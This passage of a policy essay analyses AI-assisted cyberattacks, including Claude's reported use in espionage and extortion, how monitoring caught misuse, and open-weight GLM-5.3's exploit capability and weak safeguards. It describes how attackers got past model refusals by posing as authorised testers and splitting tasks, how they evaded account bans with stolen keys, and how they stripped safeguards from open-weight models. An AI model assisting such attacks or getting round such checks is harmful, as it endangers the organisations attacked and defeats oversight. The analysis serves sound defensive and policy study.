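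A government can hire more hackers, so Claude may have saved the espionage group money without letting it do anything it couldn't have done anyway. Someone working alone has more to gain. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published three months earlier, describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money to keep it private. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped decide which data to take, read the victims' financial records to suggest a ransom, and wrote the threats. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

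The same report describes a ransomware seller in Britain who charged $400 to $1,200 for a package. Anthropic concluded that the seller couldn't write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. This case resembles the old exploit kit trade more than the espionage campaign, because Claude helped make a product and took no part in the attacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, most of which involved AI agents carrying out or coordinating the attack. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data, took login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group used agents to check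 whether security products recognised its malicious software, and to rebuild the software if it was recognised. Defenders could previously slow such a group down by publishing a new way to detect its tools.

Anthropic's evidence supports the claim that a few people can now do the work of many better than it supports Anthropic's own conclusion, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop similarly reported that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The cases don't fully support either statement. The Russian group was probably one of the most experienced in the world. Another group, which worked from China and targeted about 50 organisations, included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. These people could tell whether Claude's results made sense.

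More autonomy didn't always mean more damage, either. In several of the most serious break-ins, according to Anthropic, a person directed every step.

### New abilities or cheaper labour

AI companies have mostly reported that their models make attackers faster. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), from that October, found no evidence of new tactics and no sign that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described gains in productivity when attackers researched their targets, deceived people and wrote malicious software. (GTIG is Google's threat intelligence group.)

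In May, Google's next edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reported the first case in which Google believed a criminal group had used AI to find and exploit a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. The flaw let an attacker who already had a password skip the second login check. The group planned to use it on a large scale, but Google told the maker first and may have prevented the attacks. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included textbook explanations and an invented severity score. It didn't think the model was its own Gemini.

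In September, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) summarised Google's finding that criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate their attacks. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a growing move from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents.

Anthropic's September report takes a similar view, finding no operation that relied on an entirely new technique and attributing the change to cheaper labour. That fairly describes the methods, which included stolen passwords, deceptive emails and unpatched software, but some of the flaws were new. The Chinese group had agents looking for unknown flaws in security products around the clock, and one effort produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month. The French-speaking activist used an undocumented flaw to get into at least four websites.

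OpenAI's finding of "no novel capabilities" can also mislead, because a capability that already exists can still be new to the person using it. Intelligence services could already attack dozens of organisations at once. If one activist can now do so with Claude, Claude has given that activist a new ability, even though the attacks look familiar to defenders. The finding is therefore compatible with a large marginal uplift for some of OpenAI's users.

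### Why coordination may be the scarce step

Someone using free hacking tools still has to run them against each network, interpret the output, decide what to try next and keep going for days. The anonymous markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied sold plenty of components but not this kind of continuing work. If an agent can do that work, keeping attackers off the agent could prevent a good deal of harm, while refusing to write another scanning program prevents almost none.

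A rough calculation shows why cheap labour matters. An attack is worth making if

*p* × *V* > *L*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what a success brings in and *L* is the cost of the labour. In an invented example, an attack on a small firm has a 10% chance of earning $10,000, so the attacker can expect $1,000. If the work takes $3,000 of skilled labour, the firm isn't worth attacking. If an agent does it for $100, the firm is. Now suppose safeguards cost the attacker another $1,500 in lost accounts, replacement access and wasted time. The firm is safe again, although the attack is still possible. The same safeguards wouldn't protect a hospital that might pay $500,000, where the expected income is $50,000.

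One person with agents can attack many organisations at once, so in this case *n* in the formula for the harm a safeguard prevents should count attempted attacks rather than people.

The best data on this come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The espionage group scored 100. Yet it used only 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of attack methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and some low-risk accounts used more. Technical skill also correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous users stand out by how they coordinate the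 model's work.

The evidence is suggestive but partly circular, because the score includes Anthropic's own judgment of how much Claude helped. A group that handed most of its work to Claude was therefore bound to score highly. Such heavy delegation was also unusual in the sample, where most accounts used Claude for programming rather than coordination. About two-thirds used it to develop malicious software, while only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

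That may be changing. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. Members of the open forums that Hughes and colleagues studied still used agents mostly for dull administrative work.

Coordination software is becoming easy to get too. Several attackers in Anthropic's September report used free, public programs that connect a model to hacking tools and manage its tasks, much as the Chinese espionage group's software had done a year earlier. A provider can't withdraw these programs, but it can still deny attackers the model that makes the decisions. That helps only as long as they can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

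### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security experts disagreed about how much of the 2025 campaign Claude had run. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks "trivial" but worried about how much the AI had coordinated them. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the overall claim was probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure and argued that existing scripts and automation could have made the attackers similarly efficient.

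Mitrokotsa's objection about scripts matters more than the exact percentage. If ordinary automation would have served the group as well, then even if Claude had refused every request, it would have prevented little. But somebody has to write those scripts and adapt them to unusual networks, and the group gave that work to Claude. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same targets, so we don't know how much work Claude saved. The more general doubt, that a model can't link the stages of an attack without human checks, is much weaker since two OpenAI models broke into UK AISI's simulated network unaided, though that result doesn't show what an older Claude model did in 2025.

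Anthropic estimated the 80% to 90% figure from the speed, number and pattern of requests. Outsiders can't check it. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so the estimate may leave out any work people did on their own computers.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that some researchers thought the announcement was marketing meant to exaggerate what AI can do. The broadcaster WDBO pointed out that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when the September 2026 report came out. A story about a powerful model and an alert security team could help the sale. But the same reports document that Anthropic's product helped criminals rob people, which few companies would advertise for its own sake.

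Selection is a bigger problem than exaggeration. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Even the 832 accounts were only those with enough detail to analyse. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams, influence operations and similar activity, so a reader comparing the two companies' reports might wrongly conclude that only Claude attracts hackers. These publications show that such attacks happen, but not how often they happen or how much misuse the companies missed.

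### What refusals missed and monitoring caught

Claude's refusals failed at the start of both the espionage campaign and the 17-victim extortion scheme. The attackers claimed to be doing authorised security tests, and the espionage group also split its work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Better training might catch some of these lies, but attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Strengthening cyber resilience*. A model that refused every task involving them would turn away defenders too, as Hugging Face's staff found.

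Monitoring an account's activity provides more evidence than checking a single request. Anybody could ask a model to examine one server, but thousands of requests, at several operations per second, against organisations in different countries are much harder to explain as a security test. Anthropic says that sustained activity eventually led it to detect the espionage group. OpenAI likewise says that it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges.

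Monitoring can also catch people whose requests are innocent. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities, to earn money for their government. Building the visible parts of websites and applications made up 61% of their use of Claude, and job interviews made up another 10%. A model would have had no reason to refuse these requests. Anthropic found the accounts with the help of public reporting and information from other organisations, then banned them.

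An investigation produces evidence as well as bans. In the espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and warned victims and the authorities. It also used what it learned to improve its filters. Refusing a request does none of this, and an attacker can learn from the refusal which wording to avoid next time.

The published information about timing is patchy:

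| Case | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| North Korean malware group, October 2024 | Automatic bans on two of four new accounts before their first prompt |
| Chinese espionage in Vietnam, reported August 2025 | Nine-month campaign, found through a one-off search by investigators |
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Attacks within about a month; no detection time |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Detection in mid-September; no start date |
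| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Use of one stolen access key for about three weeks |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | A month-long campaign run entirely on stolen keys |

The periods in the last two rows aren't necessarily detection times, since a key may have stopped working for some other reason. Still, they are weeks long, and some of the break-ins took two or three hours. Detection after a break-in is too late for the first victim, but it can protect later ones. If the extortionist's 17 victims were spread evenly over 30 days, a ban on the tenth day would have spared about 11 of them, provided the criminal couldn't carry on with another account or model.

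After the bans in October 2024, the North Korean group abandoned its two remaining Claude accounts without using them. But its wider campaign went on to compromise more than 140 victims, so the bans denied the group one tool without stopping it. Malicious software can also remain in use after the account that produced it is gone. A Russian-speaking developer's programs appeared on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, within two hours of Claude writing the code, which suggests that they may already have been in use.

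Stolen access makes bans even harder. The activist used keys belonging to customers who had built Claude into their own software, and mixed the attacks with those customers' normal traffic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that attackers have also spread their work across several companies' models. Each provider may therefore see only part of an operation.

Monitoring can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters for chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. A filter for cyber misuse could fail in the same way.

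Anthropic has since tried to act earlier. Guru and colleagues report that its most capable models now have safeguards that block clearly prohibited work, such as making ransomware, as soon as someone asks for it. For riskier tasks that both attackers and defenders perform, Anthropic sends users through a programme that verifies security professionals. This deals with the weakness that the espionage group exploited, because users must now prove that they are security professionals instead of just claiming to be. However, honest testers have to do some paperwork, and a criminal could still steal a verified tester's account.

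Anthropic's September report found no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models, which have these stronger protections. That is encouraging, but the older models may have been good enough for attackers, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

### Do attackers avoid models that watch them?

Monitoring would matter little if serious attackers avoided monitored models. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that they are unlikely to rely heavily on services where dedicated teams will watch and block them, and points out that they can adapt open-weight models instead. He also thinks that AI has mostly improved existing tactics so far, and that defenders have more to gain from it than attackers do.

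The published cases don't fit his prediction well. Russian and Chinese espionage groups used Claude for a large part of their work, though they have good reason to fear exposure. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days while trying more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed. Google describes a professional trade in anonymous access to premium models, with software that registers new accounts automatically and exploits free trials. One group sold "discounted Claude" that was really another company's model, and stole its customers' login details. That fraud would hardly have worked if criminals and people looking for a discount had been content with any model.

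But a provider sees only the attackers who use its models. Those who followed Saxe's reasoning and ran a model on their own computers don't appear in Anthropic's 832 accounts, and nobody knows how many of them there are. As far as Google could tell, the criminals with the unknown software flaw used some model other than Gemini, and it could have been an open-weight one. The trade in stolen keys also partly supports Saxe, because attackers who buy somebody else's key are trying to escape the monitoring, even though they still want the monitored model.

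The cases up to August 2026 therefore suggest that attackers dislike monitoring but put up with it to get a better model. They used stolen keys, opened new accounts and risked exposure, which implies that the alternatives were worse for at least some of their work. This could change quickly. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* calls the current lead in cyber capabilities temporary and says these capabilities will almost certainly become available worldwide.

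Saxe is less opposed to safeguards than his prediction might suggest. He wants providers to make their strongest cyber models widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response. He objects to restrictions that stop defenders from using the models, but he would keep the measures that caught the espionage group. If those measures lead an attacker to use a weaker model instead, they have prevented some misuse of the stronger one, even though the provider has no account to ban.

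## GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model with weak safeguards

Attackers have put up with monitoring because hosted models were better than anything they could run themselves. That advantage shrank in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. This open-weight model writes working attacks on software about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public since April. GLM-5.3's own safeguards do little to stop misuse, so attackers can now use it for free for many tasks that hosted models refuse. Restricting Mythos Preview could still have helped by giving defenders time, but how much it helped depends on how long the delay was and what defenders did with it.

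### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, so they could look for flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to write exploits.

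Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that as an agent it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost. Government testers rated it lower. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put its cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached the same conclusion for short tasks, but found that on long simulated break-ins GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That put the best open-weight model four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

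In late July, open-weight models still couldn't do what had made Mythos Preview alarming. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

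Three weeks later, on August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, and considered it so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks. During that time, selected security partners used the model while Z.ai strengthened its controls. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

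ExploitBench scores show how quickly the gap closed. Each score is the share of milestones a model reached, from crashing the software to taking control of it.

| Model | Who could use it | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, by download (planned for late July) | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, as a hosted model | 38.1% | CAISI |
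| GPT-5.5 | The public, as a hosted model | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, by download | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted defenders | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted organisations | 78.0% | Z.ai |

Small differences in this table mean little, because testers set up the benchmark in different ways. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one government test and 24% in another, a difference about as large as the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

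In Anthropic's direct comparison of the two models, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference could easily be luck. A 12% success rate also doesn't offer much protection, since an attacker can keep trying at little cost, though the successes probably cluster on the easier flaws.

Other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute concluded that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks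 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

### How long the delay was, and who caused it

GLM-5.3 was announced 129 days after Mythos Preview. Counted to the end of Z.ai's two-week pause, around August 28, the gap is 143 days, or a little under five months. The pause accounts for about a tenth of that total.

Anthropic's restriction achieved less than those 143 days suggest. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, so Z.ai would have needed to build its own model even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone. The restriction did make it harder for attackers to use Mythos Preview itself, through jailbreaks or the kind of stolen accounts they used for other Claude models.

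OpenAI also had such a model, GPT-5.5, which it released to the public with safeguards. AISI names GPT-5.5 alongside Mythos Preview as one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but solved more of a set of difficult hacking puzzles (70.5% against 65.6%). Defenders' head start therefore depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's restriction. If either company had let attackers use its model freely, the other's caution would have helped defenders much less.

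### What GLM-5.3's safeguards do

Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 in several ways, including screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded files, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

Refusals in the earlier GLM-5.2 depended heavily on whether the user admitted to bad intentions. CAISI sent it 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without saying why. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work either.

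GLM-5.3 seems no harder to misuse than other open-weight models. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test, using simple techniques that never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison, but government tests also found weak safeguards in other open-weight models. People can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards altogether, so CAISI treats its own results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

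In the formula for harm prevented, GLM-5.3's own refusals leave almost no gap between *U* and *S*. They may deter someone who uses the model through a service that leaves them in place, but someone with the model's files and some skill can get nearly everything the model can provide.

### Who should host the altered copies

A user doesn't need even that much skill if someone else has already removed the safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the company hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. The count predates GLM-5.3 and covers models of every size, many of them probably too weak to help with a serious attack. It doesn't show how many people downloaded the models or why.

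Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The dispute is over whether removing a model's refusals counts as designing it for those purposes. In early October the company took down one model that its creator had advertised for attacks, but it left others up and didn't tell Stokel-Walker why. A developer who makes software for removing refusals told him that the result is merely a model that answers every question. Honest users may want that, including security testers whose requests a normal model refuses.

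Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and giving everybody a model with the safeguards already removed. The closure of HackForums' booter section supports him, since attacks fell even though every supplier stayed in business. Taking down altered models could similarly put off people with little skill or patience. It wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded, and the archive of deleted image models on 4chan shows how easily such files survive.

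### What hosted safeguards still withhold

Anthropic had a stronger restricted model by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos 5 as a version of the public model Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. They also report a timed test by Z.ai:

| Attack-development tasks completed | In two hours | In six hours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 |
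| Mythos 5 | 181 | 247 |

This is close to the comparison that the uplift trials never made, between what people could do with Fable 5 if Anthropic removed its cyber safeguards (Mythos 5) and what they can do with a free alternative (GLM-5.3). If Fable 5's safeguards block all such work, they keep someone with GLM-5.3 and six hours from completing 117 of the 247 tasks, or 47%. The gap may be wider for long projects, because the extra four hours let Mythos 5 complete 66 more tasks, while GLM-5.3 completed only 25 more.

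The figure is a limited measure of harm, because a criminal needs only one exploit that works against the right target and may find it among the 130. Axios also lists Fable 5, without mentioning Mythos 5, among the models that beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's testing. If Z.ai tested the public version with its safeguards on, those safeguards withhold less than 47%. Still, the comparison suggests that hosted safeguards keep some value even when a free model is as good as Mythos Preview, provided that the hosted models keep improving.

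If open-weight models stay about five months behind, each restriction helps for only about five months, so developers would have to restrict each new model too to maintain the benefit.

### What defenders did with the time

Participants in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Finding a flaw protects users only after a developer fixes it and they install the fix. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported on VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. By the count of VulnCheck, which tracks software vulnerabilities, 217 flaws were marked as fixed and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a fix.

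The true share of flaws fixed may be higher, because a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. Maintainers may also have fixed the most dangerous flaws first. But even if four fixes went unrecorded for every one in the ledger, more than three-quarters of the reported flaws would still have been open in November, well after GLM-5.3 came out.

Installing fixes also takes time, so the length of a delay matters. In research cited by Allodi and colleagues, fixes took more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable computers. Suppose a fix was available on the first day and reached 90% in exactly six months, with the same share of the still-vulnerable computers receiving it each day. About 84% of computers would have the fix after 143 days, but only about 16% would have it after the two weeks that Z.ai allowed. Z.ai's pause could help its partners prepare, but it was far too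 short for most users to install fixes.

A delay can prevent attacks even if defenders fix nothing during it. In another invented example, criminals with access to a model would carry out 100 more successful attacks a month, so keeping it from them for 4.7 months prevents 470 attacks. If defenders have also closed 4% of the flaws that attackers would have used, and attacks fall in proportion, the fixes prevent another 48 attacks over the following year, or 480 if they have closed 40%. Because so few flaws have been marked as fixed, most of the benefit of restricting Mythos Preview probably came from the months when attackers had no comparable model, and only a little from fixes.

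That first benefit exists only if attackers would have made good use of the model. Whether they would is the main subject of dispute.

### Lambert's argument and the October disclosures

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some people expected terrible consequences if it escaped. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. By early October, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes his October 6 newsletter post, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He argued there that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview frightening, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine".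 He thought attacks would have increased, but by accelerating an existing trend rather than through a sudden jump in risk.

Lambert also pointed out that people who warned about open-weight models had in effect made a testable prediction. It is fair to hold them to it, after years of both sides arguing mostly about hypothetical models.

But a month was a short test. Criminals have often been slow to adopt new methods, and even exploit kits mostly relied on flaws that had been public for months. By October 6, some attackers who started using GLM-5.3 in September might not have finished a campaign, and some victims might not have noticed the break-in.

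Another problem with Lambert's comparison is that defenders had used Mythos Preview for more than four months by the time GLM-5.3 came out in August, so a quiet September doesn't show that April would have been quiet too. The strength of this objection depends on the evidence that defenders used those months well. If they fixed few of the flaws they found, software in August was nearly as vulnerable as in April, and the comparison is better than it first appears. People who think Project Glasswing achieved a great deal have more reason to reject the comparison.

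More disclosures of critical flaws followed, including PHP2Shell and another involving GitLab, a service for software developers. People began to call the month "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. On October 29, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions. However, Lambert warns that cryptocurrency companies are a poor guide to new dangers because they have a long history of thefts.

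On October 30 Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it." He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also thought he should have given more credit to the people in AI safety who had reasonably predicted a period of instability. He still expected the industry to muddle through, and saw the hurried work on fixes as a sign that the system was working.

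His revised position seems about right for the evidence he had. A disclosure often means that someone found a flaw and told the people who could fix it, which is different from an attack. We would expect a surge of disclosures if defenders had started using better tools. The harm depends on how many flaws attackers exploit before users are protected.

VulnCheck's figures are more useful for this. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, and that VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, so twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 instead of 700. The real increase could be larger, because attackers have had little time to exploit the newest ones.

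A doubling in a year fits Lambert's "acceleration" better than it fits predictions of disaster. It is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, though, since the model was available for less than a quarter of the year. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure how many people each one hurt.

### Can anyone trace an attack to an open-weight model?

Lambert describes October as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. The claim is about AI in general, and it doesn't establish that an open-weight model found any of the flaws or was used in any of the thefts.

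In August, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used "open-source AI agents" in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. The phrase may refer only to the free software that directs a model, which attackers have also used with Claude, and Axios doesn't name the model. The model was almost certainly not a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, because Dream's finding came out in the same week that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and began its two-week pause. The attack is evidence that attackers have used free agent software, but not that they have used GLM-5.3.

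The July break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fill the gap either, because it involved OpenAI's models. The defenders used the open-weight model in that incident, GLM-5.2, to help them investigate.

Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert quotes this result to show how much else has to go right for an attacker, who still needs to get victims to the page. But customers of the old exploit kits could already buy visitors cheaply, and new exploits were harder to get. Automatic browser updates shorten the time an exploit works, as they helped to do with the old kits, so an attacker today would need a steady supply of new ones, which a model that can keep writing exploits could provide.

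Even if attackers use GLM-5.3 often, investigators may struggle to prove it. After an attack that used a hosted model, the provider can check its logs, which is how Anthropic could describe so many cases in detail. Nobody keeps such logs for a model on a private computer. An attacker's code may look machine-written, but for one such exploit, Google could say only that its own model probably hadn't produced it. Published cases would therefore mostly involve hosted models even if attackers used both kinds equally. The number of confirmed open-weight attacks is a poor measure of how many have happened, but this isn't evidence that many have gone unconfirmed.

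### Saxe's case for giving defenders more

Joshua Saxe's objections to restrictions on hosted models began with GLM-5.2. In June, he argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers had previously run a real risk, because a provider's logs could later expose their methods and targets, and that a capable open-weight model removed that risk. He predicted an underground trade in private access to such models, and thought attackers would probably begin relying on AI agents in earnest before the end of 2026.

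The malware subscription service that Sophos found in September fits his prediction. But the automated hacking tool on sale in October still relied on stolen access to AI models, four months after GLM-5.2 became free to download.

Cost may be part of the explanation. Saxe says that running GLM-5.2 privately takes eight H200s, which are powerful data-centre chips that few individual criminals own. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost $46 with the model, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But the $46 figure is based on the prices of Z.ai's own service, where the company could watch its customers. Someone who wants both privacy and a low price needs a host that doesn't check what its customers are doing, and Saxe expects criminals to build such services. Until these hosts are common and reliable, people without much money or skill will still have some difficulty misusing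 open-weight models.

Saxe would still give defenders wide access to monitored hosted models, even if some attackers also gain access. He argues that defenders have the advantage in a race to adopt AI because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. He adds that a skilled, well-funded team could already break into any organisation it wanted, so a better model helps that team less than it helps a struggling security department.

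Hugging Face's staff met refusals while defending their own systems, which supports his argument. Restricting Mythos Preview to selected partners also left out many other defenders, including small companies that can't afford experts. If the restriction did little to keep similar abilities from attackers after August, it makes sense to ask why most defenders should have to use a weaker model.

But judging by the backlog of reported flaws, defenders sometimes need help dealing with flaws more urgently than they need a model that finds more. Somebody has to confirm each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and persuade users to install it. If thousands more organisations had used Mythos Preview to search for flaws in April, the same maintainers might just have received a longer list. Wider access would help more if people used the model to write and test fixes, or to detect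 break-ins. Saxe wants security companies to have the models so that they can build products that do this, and he thinks defenders have fixed flaws found with AI far faster than attackers have exploited new ones. He could be right despite the backlog, because attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, but they still have many unfixed ones to choose from.

Giving vetted defenders a model a few months before everyone else can help if they use that time to fix the worst flaws. Once a comparable free model is available, attackers no longer need the restricted one, so keeping it from other defenders is harder to justify. This favours loosening restrictions as open-weight models catch up, although the strongest hosted models would still need safeguards for work that no free model can do.

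Others think trying to deny attackers access is pointless. A column in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls it "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on tightening security in their own and private systems. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right points. It is too late to withhold GLM-5.3's weights, but defenders can still change how quickly they fix the flaws it can find.
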